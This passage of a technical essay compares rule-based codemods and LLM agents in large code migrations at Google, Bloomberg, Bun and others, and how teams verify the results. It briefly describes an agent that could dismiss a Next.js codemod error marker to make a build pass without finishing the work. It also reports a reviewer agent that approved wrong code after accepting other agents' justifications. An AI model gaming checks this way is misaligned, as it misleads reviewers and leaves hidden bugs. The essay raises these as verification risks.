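Slack used rules to make a weak model more reliable. Asana's result suggests that a current model no longer needs that help for this conversion. A rule-based pass could still reduce how much code people have to read closely, but only if the agent didn't change the converted lines. Asana's project also had an independent remainder of edits that improved test coverage, fixed poor tests and cleaned up an even older testing framework.

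### Marks that can stop a build

Comments like Slack's are easy to overlook, but some upgrade tools make them harder to ignore. Where the Next.js codemod can't convert a call to `cookies()`, it can produce code like this, shortened from an example by Next.js:

```tsx
const token =
  /* @next-codemod-error Await this API and update its callers */
  (cookies() as unknown as UnsafeUnwrappedCookies).get('token')
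```

The words after `as` make the type checker treat the result as if it were available immediately, as it used to be. The type checker therefore doesn't report the unfinished call, so the comment has to flag it instead. The comment stops the build and also causes an error when a programmer runs the site during development, according to Next.js' *Dynamic APIs are Asynchronous*.

A programmer can clear the error by finishing the work and deleting the comment. If no change is needed, they can replace `@next-codemod-error` with `@next-codemod-ignore`, and the Next.js developers ask them to explain why. But changing the prefix clears the error whether or not the work is finished, so an agent trying to get the build to pass could change it without doing the work.

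The unfinished call would still work in Next.js 15, which temporarily allows the old usage. Version 16 removes support for it, according to Next.js' *How to upgrade to version 16*. If someone wrongly dismissed a mark during one upgrade, the call could therefore fail after the next.

Reviewers can search for new `@next-codemod-ignore` comments, but not all of them will reflect an agent's decisions. Another Next.js codemod adds comments with the same prefix when it temporarily exempts pages from a new check. If an agent runs the codemods and then finishes the upgrade, as Next.js now recommends, both kinds can end up in one diff unless the agent commits the codemods' output first.

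Svelte, another framework for building web interfaces, is less strict. Its migration tool leaves comments containing `@migration-task` where someone must finish the work. Svelte's instructions say to search for that marker before considering the migration complete, but don't mention a build failure if users forget. They also suggest running one migration task at a time and committing the result, to make the changes easier to review.

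The comments can be quite specific. In one example from a guide to the tool hosted by Mintlify, the comment gives the reason a statement can't use Svelte's new `$derived` feature, which is that the program already has a variable named `derived`. It also includes a fix, which is to rename the variable and try again. The guide has a short script that finds files with such marks and prints a warning. A team could make its automatic checks fail instead, since they only need to search for fixed text.

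That would still miss some unfinished work. When Svelte's tool can't determine what an old statement is for, it may wrap it in a temporary function called `run`, which imitates most of the old behaviour. Svelte advises replacing many of these wrappers later, and they can be found by searching for `svelte/legacy`, the package that supplies them. But version 5 still supports the old syntax, so neither the wrappers nor the code that the tool skipped will necessarily cause an error.

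The lack of a mark doesn't prove that the tool's edits are correct either. *fix: don't blank css on migration error* (paoloricciuti, 2024) corrected a bug in Svelte's tool. When the tool failed to convert a component, it left a comment about the failure but also erased the component's styling, which the comment didn't mention.

Slack had a related problem when it moved its automated build pipelines from Jenkins to GitHub Actions. An importer reported some of them as fully converted, but Slack's engineers decided they had to look at every pipeline anyway. After reading several dozen of the converted files, they identified four main kinds of correction, including using Slack's own copies of outside components that had usage limits.

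## Two Google migrations counted by commits, lines and edits

Google has published fuller counts than Slack for two migrations. One prepared programs for a new kind of processor, and deterministic tools made most of the commits. The other made room for larger ID numbers in Google's advertising system, and a language model wrote most of the edits. Google was using AI for both kinds of work in May 2026, according to Rogers and Ranganathan (2026). The counts are unusually complete because Google keeps billions of lines of code in one repository, whose history also records changes to settings and documentation.

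### Making programs run on Arm

An instruction set is the list of basic operations a processor can carry out. Google's programs ran on x86 processors, but Google has been adding servers that use a different instruction set, Arm. A program built for x86 won't run on Arm, so Google builds each program for both from the same source code. In *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025) analysed 38,156 of the project's commits, which engineers had marked with a keyword.

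The engineers started by working with the teams behind a few of Google's largest programs. Most of the problems they found were in tests and settings, although they had expected trouble from code that depended on x86 and did find some. For example, some tests required two decimal numbers to match exactly, and some memory limits suited only x86. The engineers could not work with every team this way on the remaining 100,000 or so programs, so Google automated as much as it could. It had moved about 30,000 programs by October 2025. A December 2026 update to *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025) reports that the number has doubled to about 60,000, and that these programs use around 75% of the processing time on Google's servers.

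For the long list of smaller programs, engineers generated one very large change, and a system named Rosie split it into many small commits according to who owned the code. Rosie then ran the affected tests on each commit, asked the owners to review it and submitted it. One of these large changes added the following line to projects' Blueprint files, which tell Google's release system what to build and test:

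```
arm_variant_mode = ::blueprint::VariantMode::VARIANT_MODE_RELEASE,
```

Rosie keeps files that depend on each other in the same commit, as Wright explains, but it does not write the edits. Christopher and colleagues count a commit as automated if it came through Rosie. That is a good sign that a program generated the commit, but the program may not have been deterministic. In another Google project, a language model converted 5,359 test files to a newer testing library, and Google's system for large-scale changes split up the results in the same way, according to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025). For the Arm migration, though, Christopher and colleagues describe the standard changes as fixed-function, so it is reasonable to treat Rosie's commits as the mechanical part.

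### Most of the commits but few of the lines

Rosie made 31,984 of the 38,156 commits, or 83.82%. The other 6,172 commits give a remainder ratio of about 16% by commits. But Rosie's commits contain only 14.15% of the migration's 734,621 changed lines. The other commits contain about 630,700, so the remainder ratio by lines is about 86%. The average Rosie commit changed about 3 lines, and the average for other commits was about 102.

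Neither percentage is a good estimate of how much code people had to read closely. Counting commits gives a one-line setting the same weight as a rewritten algorithm, while counting lines gives a lot of weight to a few large commits that anyone could check quickly. For example, 19 trivial commits account for 238,289 lines, or 32.4% of the total. One removed an obsolete porting tool (57,000 lines), and another updated a list of performance tests (23,000 lines). Without those 19, the remainder would still be at least 79% of the lines.

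Much of the rest is work that supported the migration, such as building its tools (125,536 lines), monitoring and analysing performance (115,343) and writing documentation (24,115). Together these make up 36% of all the lines, including some of the trivial ones. Rollbacks and cleanup are another 22%. No migration rule could have produced a new dashboard or a guide for engineers, so counting such work is little help in judging how well the rules worked.

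A fairer count would include only changes to code, tests and build settings. Christopher and colleagues give Rosie's share of each kind of work as a rounded whole percentage, and those figures leave a remainder of about 8% of commits and 56% of lines. The gap between commits and lines is still large, partly because Rosie made 95% of the commits to build settings but only 63% of the line changes.

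The table shows some differences between kinds of work. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, sorted the commits into these groups, so the boundaries are approximate.

| Kind of work | Commits | Lines | Rosie's share of commits | Rosie's share of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, packaging and release settings | 32,204 | 139,611 | 95% | 63% |
| Choice of tests to run on Arm, and their limits | 1,303 | 13,783 | 53% | 8% |
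| Code that differs between processors | 236 | 16,235 | 22% | 28% |
| Changes to the tests themselves | 276 | 37,052 | 3% | 1% |
| Assembly and processor-specific operations | 74 | 4,454 | 1% | 0% |
| Performance improvements for Arm | 18 | 2,080 | 0% | 0% |
| Memory-model fixes | 12 | 49 | 0% | 0% |
| Migration tools | 644 | 125,536 | 2% | 1% |
| Documentation | 369 | 24,115 | 0% | 0% |

Assembly is written in a processor's own instructions, so someone has to rewrite it for a new instruction set. Memory-model fixes concern programs that do several things at once. Suppose one part of a program writes a result and then sets a flag to show that the result is ready. On x86, another part that reads the flag as set will also read the new result. On Arm, it may read an old value instead, unless the programmer has made the processor keep the two writes in order.

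The memory-model fixes total 49 lines, less than 0.01% of the lines in the migration. A reviewer could read them in minutes, but judging them requires understanding how every part of the program uses the same data, so they are among the edits that most need an expert.

Changes to the programs' code, as opposed to their tests and settings, make up 378 commits. Rosie made about 50 of them. The other 325 or so are under 1% of the migration's commits, and their roughly 21,000 lines are about 3% of its lines. The hope behind separating the remainder looks justified here, since only a small part of a huge project required people to reason about how a program behaves. But finding that part required sorting the commits by kind of work, because setting aside only Rosie's commits would have left a reviewer with 6,172 to look through.

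### An agent for the failures

Rosie's standard changes can't handle unexpected failures, so Google built CogniPort, an AI agent that starts when a program does not build for Arm or one of its tests fails.

CogniPort consists of three loops. The outer loop calls one of the other two, a build fixer or a test fixer, depending on what is wrong. In each loop, the model reasons for one step, calls a tool (to search the code or run a test, for instance) and receives the output. The fixer edits files and tries again until the build or test succeeds, or until the agent gives up or reaches a step limit.

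Christopher and colleagues tested the CogniPort agent by undoing past commits one at a time and checking whether it could repair the damage. They used 245 commits that engineers had made without AI. Each commit changed code, tests or build settings, could be undone cleanly, and had a build or test to check the repair. CogniPort repaired 30%, and did best on tests, processor-specific code, and mismatches in how the processors represent data. Memory-model fixes were among the hardest, though the sample contained very few. Ranganathan and Dobson report that, with newer Gemini models, the success rate on Google's evaluation set had risen to 73.5% by December 2026.

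Christopher and colleagues call their result directional. A wrong repair counts as a success if it passes the test. Some repairs may also have been easier than the original work, because later commits had already solved part of the problem or because the rest of a longer fix was still in place. The agent reacts to failed builds and tests, so its score doesn't measure whether it can make necessary edits that cause no such failure when missing.

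### Fewer refusals, then central approval

Owners had to agree to the early changes that turned on Arm for their programs. They refused 5% of the time over roughly the first 300 packages and 0.6% of the time over about 600 more. In the final phase, Google approved the commits centrally and recorded no refusals. Christopher and colleagues attribute the acceptance to a careful choice of programs, growing trust in the automation, and messages that answered likely objections in advance.

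The fall in refusals is weak evidence that owners had checked the edits and found them correct. Wright reports that owners often give large-scale changes only a cursory review because they trust the teams that generate them. Google therefore sends such changes to owners only when their knowledge of the code is needed. The rest go to a global approver, who can approve changes anywhere in the repository and knows what the change should look like. The approver uses a tool that automatically approves commits matching the expected pattern, and reads only those that don't match, usually because of a merge conflict or a fault in the tooling.

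This resembles a replay check, except that the tool compares the edits with a pattern instead of rerunning the rule. It suits a change that adds the same line to thousands of files, and it avoids the long waits at Bloomberg, where the owners had to decide on each pull request.

Google could rely on light review partly because it also monitored the programs after release. A system called CHAMP moves a program to Arm servers gradually and compares its errors and crashes with those of the copies still on x86. If the Arm copies do worse, CHAMP takes the program off Arm, reports a bug to its owners and tries again in 30 days. In one set of changes to release settings, Google rolled back 1.8% of programs in early testing and less than 0.8% in the final phase.

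### Widening identifiers from 32 to 64 bits

Google Ads gives ID numbers to users, merchants, campaigns and much else. It originally stored many of them as 32-bit numbers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647. Google expected to run out of IDs sooner than planned, so it began converting them to 64 bits. Nikolov and colleagues report that doing the whole conversion by hand would have taken hundreds of years of engineers' time.

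In Java, the basic edit replaces the type `int` with `long`. A rule could do that in seconds if it could identify which numbers were IDs, but the programs store IDs as ordinary integers, like prices or quantities. Type information lets OpenRewrite distinguish two libraries' `log.info()` calls, but it doesn't help when an ID and a price are both `int`. *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024) reports that Google's established tools work well for uniform changes with few exceptions but struggle with changes that span several components and their tests.

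Google therefore used deterministic tools to find the places to edit and check the results, and a model to write the edits. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 of these migrations, one for each kind of ID, which three developers carried out over twelve months.

The process starts from the definition of an ID. Kythe, Google's index of the links between pieces of code, lists every place that reads or sets the ID directly. The system then looks for references to those places, then references to the new ones, and stops at a distance of five, up from three in an earlier version. Going further adds many places, few of which matter, but Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may make the system miss some that do.

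The search deliberately returns too much, so the system sorts the places into four categories:

- "Not-migrated" places definitely need a change. An example is a test that sets the ID to −5, a value that still fits in 32 bits.
- "Irrelevant" places definitely don't need one. Many are definitions of functions or classes that happen to contain a reference.
- "Relevant" places use the ID, but no pattern settles whether they need a change.
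- "Left-over" places fit none of the other descriptions. A developer investigates each one and records the decision, which the system uses on its next nightly run.

The model receives whole files in which comments mark lines as "not-migrated" or "relevant". It may edit other lines too, and often has to. For example, the line that sets a test toy's ID may use a variable assigned two lines earlier, so the number to change is on that earlier line. The prompt also includes an instruction to use larger IDs in the tests.

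The system attempts each file three times and picks at random among the attempts that succeed. To succeed, an attempt must pass six checks, ordered from cheapest to most expensive:

1. The model returned a complete answer.
2. The edits changed something other than spacing.
3. The file still forms a valid syntax tree, and the tree differs from the original.
4. The model, shown the file before and after, agrees that the change was necessary.
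5. The program builds.
6. The regression tests, which check that existing features still work, pass.

If no attempt passes, a developer edits the file by hand. The second and third checks reject a file in which the model only rearranged the layout or added comments, but not one in which it also made a useful edit. Nikolov and colleagues found that in most cases the engineer had to undo at least some of the model's edits because they were wrong or unnecessary. They note that a program could catch many such mistakes by comparing the syntax trees before and after, for instance to find methods that the model should not have touched. That would give reviewers a deterministic check on where the model had edited, even without a rule for what it should write.

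### What the model's share measures

The 39 migrations produced 595 code changes, Google's equivalent of pull requests. The model alone wrote 214 of them (35.97%). It wrote the first version of another 229 (38.48%), which developers then edited. Developers wrote the other 152 (25.55%) without it. Ziftci and colleagues put first the combined share of the first two groups, reporting that the model generated 74.45% of the changes. Developers wrote at least part of the changes in the second and third groups, which make up 64% of the total.

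The model made 69.46% of 93,574 edits, which is the second headline figure. An edit here is one character added, removed or replaced, in the shortest series of such changes that turns the old text into the new. Replacing 31 with 63 counts as two edits. Replacing a test ID of `1` with `1000000000000L` counts as thirteen, because it adds twelve zeros and an `L`. A change to test data can therefore count as more edits than a more important change to how the program works.

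The total also includes text that never reached the shared code. Ziftci and colleagues count the model's edits from the original file to the model's version, and people's edits from that version to the final one. If the model adds a 20-character comment and a developer deletes it, 20 edits are counted for each. In their earlier account, Nikolov and Taneja report that AI wrote 80% of the code modifications in the changes Google submitted.

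Deterministic tools chose where to look and rejected bad results, but they wrote none of the code. The remainder is therefore the whole change, as in Airbnb's test conversion, and none of these figures is a remainder ratio. The 30.54% of edits that people made is the part the model didn't write.

The edits people wrote weren't necessarily the hardest either. Developers took over some files that were too long for the model to read at once or had a test already failing for an unrelated reason. Other files were in Dart, a language the model had seen too little of, or needed a special tool to update the expected test results. Developers also wrote more by hand while they were learning to use the system. Some of these obstacles have little to do with an edit's difficulty, and newer models can read much longer files.

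The developers estimated that the system halved the time a migration took, including finding the code to change and reviewing the edits. They had no time records to confirm this, and they had helped to develop the system. The system also let three people create work for many others, as the 595 changes went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. In the project that converted 5,359 test files, review was the bottleneck, and Google limited the number of changes it generated each week to avoid overwhelming the reviewers. They still had to read the model's code in that project, although about 87% of it went in unchanged.

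### The edit that nobody made

Ziftci and colleagues illustrate the migration with an invented toy shop. Each toy has a 32-bit ID whose first binary digit, or bit, is 1 if the toy was made after 2024. Programmers number the bits from the right, starting at 0, so the first bit of a 32-bit number is at position 31. In a 64-bit number it is at position 63. The line that reads it has to change, as in this simplified version:

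```java
// before
isBitOne(toy.getToyId(), 31)

// after
isBitOne(toy.getToyId(), 63)
```

The function in the example already accepts 64-bit numbers, so the program still builds with the old value of 31. The compiler doesn't check that value against the size of an ID.

Google's system would find this line and mark it as "relevant", because the line reads the ID directly. The model would then have to correct the 31, which is now wrong. Suppose it instead changes only an earlier line in the same file that stores the ID as an `int`. The file would pass the first three checks. It should also pass the fourth, because the change was necessary and the check doesn't test whether it was sufficient. The program would then build, so only the tests could reveal the mistake.

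Many tests would miss this error. When Java converts a 32-bit number to 64 bits, it fills the new positions with copies of the first bit. Any ID that fits in 32 bits therefore has the same digit at positions 31 and 63, and the old line still gives the right answer. Only some larger IDs could expose the error. The prompt's example of a large ID, 10,000,000,001, has a 0 at both positions, so a test using it would pass. An ID of 1,000,000,000,000 has a 1 at position 31 and a 0 at position 63, so a test using it could fail. In the shop, nothing would go wrong until the IDs outgrew 32 bits, perhaps long after the reviewer had approved the change.

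The reviewer would have had little chance of noticing. This line did not change, so the diff would show it at most as unchanged text near another edit. A reviewer who read both the mechanical part and the remainder could have caught the time limit that was converted twice. But leaving out a necessary edit makes the remainder smaller, and even a close reading of the whole diff doesn't reveal the omission, because the edit is in neither part.

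The Arm migration carried the same risk. Code that lacks a memory-model fix can build for Arm and pass its tests, because the failure depends on timing. Google already ran its tests with ThreadSanitizer, which detects when parts of a running program use the same data without coordinating, so teams had fixed many of these faults before the migration began.

For the IDs, reviewers could check the sorted list of places as well as the diff. For each place that the search found but nobody changed, they could ask why it didn't need to change. In the toy shop, a person would then see the line with the 31. The list would be long, but the system already separates out the places that are definitely irrelevant and stores developers' decisions about the left-over ones.

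The list omits code that the search didn't reach, such as code more than five steps from the ID's definition. Nikolov and colleagues also mention programs that write IDs out as text, far from where other code uses them. If one program saves an ID to a text file and another reads it back into a 32-bit number, Kythe may have no link to follow between them. Google relied on the owning teams' tests to catch such cases. For the two most widespread of the 39 IDs, it also released the changes slowly and watched for problems, a step the system didn't automate.

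## Bloomberg's pipelines, where the model fills in data and templates write the code

Corchero and colleagues describe two migrations at Bloomberg. In one, a model reads the old code and fills in a form, and a deterministic program writes the new code from the form. This reverses the roles in Google's ID migrations, where deterministic tools chose the places to edit and a model wrote the text. In the other Bloomberg migration, the model writes the new files itself.

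Neither migration changes what a program does. One, with about 6,700 candidate repositories, moves C++ projects from an old internal build system to CMake, which is widely used outside Bloomberg. The other, with about 1,900, changes Python programs that relied on a shared set of libraries so that each program declares and carries its own.

### How a makefile becomes a record

The old C++ projects describe their builds in makefiles. A makefile names the source files that make up a program, the libraries it uses and the flags, which are options for the compiler. An invented one, in a simplified format, might read:

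```make
PROGRAM = quotes
SRC     = main.cpp feed.cpp
SRC    += cache.cpp          # needed since the server move
LIBS    = netlib zip
FLAGS   = -O2 -DCACHE_MB=64
```

An agent with a free hand could write the new build file in many ways, and a reviewer would have to read all of it. Bloomberg's model never writes the build file. It extracts the contents of the makefile into a record, which for this example could be:

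```json
{
  "program": "quotes",
  "sources": ["main.cpp", "feed.cpp", "cache.cpp"],
  "libraries": ["netlib", "zip"],
  "flags": ["-O2", "-DCACHE_MB=64"],
  "custom_rules": []
}
```

A template, which is fixed text with gaps for the values, then produces the main lines of the CMake file:

```cmake
add_executable(quotes main.cpp feed.cpp cache.cpp)
target_compile_options(quotes PRIVATE -O2 -DCACHE_MB=64)
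target_link_libraries(quotes PRIVATE netlib zip)
```

Another team might have listed all three files on one line or put the flags first. The model should still produce the same record, so the template doesn't need a rule for every style of makefile.

A program checks the record against a schema, which lists the fields a record must have and the kind of value each one takes. The pipeline then builds the project and runs its unit tests. In the example, the schema check rejects the record if the model returns the three source files as one piece of text instead of a list. If the model leaves out `cache.cpp`, the record still fits the schema, but the build fails if another file uses a function defined there. If the model copies the last flag as `-DCACHE_MB=6`, the program gets a cache of 6 megabytes instead of 64. The record still fits the schema, the program builds, and the tests probably pass,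 because a smaller cache slows the program without making its results wrong.

A reviewer could still find that mistake quickly, because the template supplies everything except the values. Someone who has already checked it only has to compare five fields with the makefile. Corchero and colleagues point out that a wrong build file can have only two causes. Either the model extracted something incorrectly, which Bloomberg fixes by tightening the schema or the prompt, or the template has a bug, which Bloomberg fixes once for every repository.

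The remainder ratio doesn't suit this design because the template writes every line of the build file. The ratio would be zero, yet the model supplied all the values, and any of them could be wrong. The number of fields is a better guide to how much a person has to check. A replay check could rerun the template on the saved record and prove that the build file contains nothing beyond the template's output, but not that the record matches the makefile. Corchero and colleagues don't mention giving the record to the teams that own the code. Without it, those teams would have to compare the old makefile with the new CMake file.

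The paper sorts 6,121 C++ migration tasks, one per repository, into three groups, one of which needs no model. In that group of 1,877 tasks (30.7%), build settings follow a company-wide standard, and a dedicated generator can do the whole conversion. The model extracts records for the other two groups, which have 2,889 and 1,355 tasks. The 30.7% is a share of repositories, not of lines or edits, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 1,877 have finished migrating. The share also depends on Bloomberg having strictly standardised these projects before the campaign.

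### The five stages

Both migrations use the same sequence for each repository:

1. A deterministic program looks up which group the repository belongs to and collects the facts the model will need, such as its build settings.
2. A deterministic program puts those facts into the prompt for that group. The same facts always produce the same prompt.
3. The model does the migration, by extracting a record (C++) or editing files (Python).
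4. Deterministic checks test the result. If one fails, the model gets the errors and tries again, up to three times.
5. The model writes the description of the pull request, including any warnings that remain. It can't change the code at this stage.

Bloomberg's central migration team then looked through the pull requests in batches to catch obvious mistakes before passing them to the owners.

Most of the program code is in the deterministic stages. The Python tool has about 4,300 lines of deterministic code and 230 lines that call the model, along with roughly 3,600 lines of prompts and reference documents. These counts describe the tool itself and don't measure the model's share of the resulting changes.

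### Python packaging, where the model writes the files

The Python repositories ranged from single scripts with no build system to mixtures of C++ and Python, and Bloomberg did not try to fit them all into one schema. The model writes the packaging settings, rearranges the source files and updates the build. An average run took about 63 turns and 7.2 minutes, compared with 13 turns and 48 seconds for a C++ extraction.

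Some information is still determined by deterministic steps before the model starts, mainly which libraries a program needs. A Python program imports a library by its module name, which can differ from the name of the package that supplies it. For example, the module `PIL` comes from the package `pillow`. Bloomberg built one company-wide table matching module names to package names so that the model would not have to work them out for each repository.

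The pipeline also compares the modules named in the source code with those the program loaded in production. If a module appears in both, the pipeline selects the version already in use. If it appears only in the source, it may belong to a test or to code that never runs, so the model receives it without a version. If it appears only in production, another library probably brought it in, and the pipeline leaves it out. Corchero and colleagues consider this production data essential, but they did not measure its effect by running the pipeline without it on the same repositories.

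After the model finishes, the pipeline applies seven rules to check for mistakes that Bloomberg had seen repeatedly, such as old settings left in place. It also runs command-line scripts before and after the change with `--help`, which prints their instructions. A program with the wrong library can pass all these checks and fail only when its owners deploy it.

### What the owners did

Corchero and colleagues counted the pull requests opened by 30 April 2026 and recorded what had happened to them by 30 June:

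| Outcome | C++ build migration | Python packaging migration |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

Among the pull requests that owners decided on, they merged 81% of the C++ ones and 33% of the Python ones.

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of this gap to how early a check can catch an error. In the C++ migration, the schema catches malformed records, the build catches many template errors, and the unit tests catch changes in behaviour, all before anyone opens a pull request. The reviewer therefore receives a build file already known to work. In the Python migration, the only complete check is to deploy the program, so the owners carry the risk.

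That is plausible, but the two campaigns differ in too many ways to confirm it. The C++ projects were much more alike, so a fix for one often worked for others. Their campaign started earlier, and a part-time engineer supported its reviews. Owners may also see a change to the build as less risky than a change to packaging. The prompts, checks and models changed while the campaigns ran, and the people who built the system also evaluated it.

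The gap also doesn't show that templates make changes easier to review, because the C++ pull requests combined templates with a full build and unit tests. To isolate the effect of the templates, Bloomberg would have had to let the model write some of the CMake files without them and put those files through the same build and tests.

Some of the Python errors could also have been caught before they reached owners, but the pipeline lacked the necessary check. One developer complained that a change had broken unit tests and asked for the bot to run them first, which Bloomberg now plans to do.

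Owners sometimes reused work they had rejected. Of the 51 repositories whose owners rejected a Python pull request, the owners of 34 later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of those reused most of the generated changes. Some developers closed the original pull request only because they could not add their own edits to the bot's branch. When they reopened the work under their own names, it would have been harder to tell the generated edits from the human ones.

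The large number of undecided pull requests probably has more to do with the low priority of both migrations. The owners had to review and test the changes, while the benefits were long-term and spread across the company. Corchero and colleagues conclude that better generation would not have changed the merge rates much.

### Groups too small to automate

Bloomberg sorted 1,880 Python tasks into 18 categories and built dedicated prompts, data collection and checks for three of them, with 337 tasks in total. In the simplest category, where only packaging information was missing, the pipeline produced pull requests for 80.2% of tasks, compared with 56.5% and 54.5% in the other two. Most of the failures were deliberate, because the pipeline stops if it finds something it can't migrate safely, such as several packages in one repository. Those cases leave a whole repository unfinished instead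 of a few marked lines.

Corchero and colleagues found that categories of about 20 or fewer repositories were too small to justify dedicated automation. For these, a general prompt produces a rough pull request, labelled as a starting point, and a developer completes it. The team estimates that migrating one Python repository by hand takes one or two person-days, so migrating 20 would take 20 to 40. Dedicated automation has to take less effort than that to be worthwhile, and it saves only part of that time because the owners still have to review and deploy each change.

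The threshold is one team's judgement and would fall if automation took less work to build. Small size can't be the only reason that 15 categories had no dedicated prompt. They contained 1,543 tasks, about 103 each on average, so at least some were far above the threshold.

### How the boundary moved

During the project, Bloomberg replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave the model more of the generation work. For example, a program had analysed the Python imports because older models did this unreliably. With the newer model, Bloomberg relaxed that step and supplied fuller reference documents instead. After each upgrade, the team asked whether the model could now handle a case without help. If it could, the team kept the deterministic step only where that made the pipeline more reproducible or easier to debug.

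Bloomberg once used a model to sort repositories into categories, but replaced it with a lookup table because the model could put the same package in different categories on different runs.

Bloomberg never let the model do any of the verification, and it kept adding deterministic checks. Corchero and colleagues explain that one missed error at this scale could harm hundreds of repositories. As the Python migration shows, this approach protects repository owners only from errors the checks can detect.

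### The case for leaving everything to the agent

Bloomberg's experience gives some support to the view that stronger models will make the split unnecessary. Deterministic workarounds that had taken weeks to build lost much of their value within months. Models are now well beyond Opus 4.6, and agents have since done much larger migrations.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust. Moving its 535,496 lines took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in model use. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with about 64 agents running at a time. Two model reviewers examined each piece of code. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

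Other companies report work on a similar scale. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub used Copilot agents to rewrite the program that runs them in 800,000 lines of Rust, which "wasn't affordable before agents". The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reports that its individual developers migrated 10 packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines in a single month. One of them ran a whole migration, threw the code away and improved the instructions, and kept only the third version. When agents can generate code this cheaply, there is less reason to build a tool to save them work.

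Writing rules also takes time and expertise. Spotify had long used a system that ran scripts to change thousands of repositories, but only a few teams had the skill and time to write the more complex scripts. It therefore replaced the scripts with an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025). InfoQ's *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the agent was producing 1,000 merged pull requests every 10 days. The scripts could migrate 70% of Spotify's code in under a week, but the report describes the other 30% as extremely difficult. An agent that can handle the difficult 30% can presumably handle the rest, which would leave Spotify with one system to maintain instead of two.

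These cases count against one argument for the split, that models need rules to get the edits right. Slack's model needed rules in 2024, but Asana's agents got the edits right without them in 2026. The rewrites of Bun and Copilot, though, are weak evidence about migrations that repeat one edit many times. Translating a program into another language changes nearly every line, so there is no large group of identical edits to separate from the rest.

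Uber had such a group, and it reached the opposite conclusion from Spotify. *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale* (Mishra and Vejju, 2026) describes how Uber used OpenRewrite to move more than 75,000 test classes to a newer version of the testing library JUnit, changing about 1.25 million lines. Uber also tried generative AI on several files at once, but this didn't work, and it then used AI only to debug failed builds and tests. Mishra and Vejju don't name the model, so a current one might do better. Gergely, in *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, counts this as a migration done with AI.

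Uber also used no agent for the remainder. Its recipe skipped files that used unsupported features, and if a converted file failed its tests, Uber restored the old version. Both versions of JUnit can run side by side, so the unconverted files caused no immediate harm. Mishra and Vejju don't say how many files were left unconverted.

### What stronger models don't change

An agent may write different code on each run even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) list causes including rounding errors, hardware differences and the number of requests processed together in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. One different token early in a run can change the rest of the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises their results from 60,000 agent runs, in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0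 percentage points.

Stronger models' results may vary less from run to run. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and extend web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times for several models. Claude Fable 5's grades had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But the grades measure whether the software works, and two programs with quite different code can earn the same grade, so a reviewer still has to read both.

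Reproducibility makes a replay check possible, which spares people from reading every edit. It would matter little if they were going to read every edit anyway. Supporters of agents could fairly argue that nobody needs to run a finished migration twice, because version control preserves the merged code exactly. But @IT's *COBOL、VMware、.NETまで* (2026), a Japanese trade report on AWS's migration service, reports AWS as saying that users asked for deterministic methods where accuracy and reproducibility are important.

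Without a rule to rerun, the reviewer has to rely on tests or on reading the code. Bun was unusually well placed to rely on tests, because its tests make more than a million checks and are written in a third language, so the same ones worked for both the Zig and Rust versions. The final change added over a million lines. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original and checked that the model reviewers were catching differences, but did not claim to have read it all.

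The tests still missed 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` removes the expression from the released version. One such expression also added a file to a list, so the released version no longer added the file. Someone comparing the two lines could easily have approved them. A rule that replaced `assert` with `debug_assert!` would have made the same mistake, but a person could have found it by studying one rule instead of a million lines.

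Having another model review the code helps, but the review can fail badly without an objective check. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how the developer Maurice Heumann used agents to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 video game. For a month, a reviewer agent approved readable code that did the wrong thing, partly because it accepted the other agents' comments justifying their changes. Heumann then added a script that compares each rebuilt function with the original program byte by byte. Anthropic's migration guide similarly recommends using a compiler, a diff or a test suite to decide whether the code is correct. The companies that let agents write everything therefore largely agree with Bloomberg on verification.

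The Bun, Asana and Bloomberg projects differ in who had to accept the changes. Sumner ran the Bun migration and decided when to merge it. At Asana, an engineer checked the agents' progress twice a day and reviewed every proposed change, according to OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026). In both cases, the people who wanted the migration reviewed it. Bloomberg's central team sent its changes to other teams, which had not asked for them and had their own work to do. A stronger model would have improved those pull requests, but the owners would still have needed time to read them.

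## Having the model write a reusable rule instead of the edit

When the same edit keeps appearing in the AI-written remainder, a model can write a rule for it and test the rule on examples. A deterministic tool can then apply the rule everywhere, which takes those edits out of the remainder. Repository owners like Bloomberg's could then review one rule instead of hundreds of edits.

Suppose a larger version of the timeout program has 50 calls that pass a name instead of a number. In 45 of them the name is a variable that holds seconds. In the other 5 it is `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT`, which the tool has already converted to milliseconds. A model might write this rule:

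```text
match:    fetch(:[url], :[limit])
replace:  fetch(:[url], :[limit] * 1000)
```

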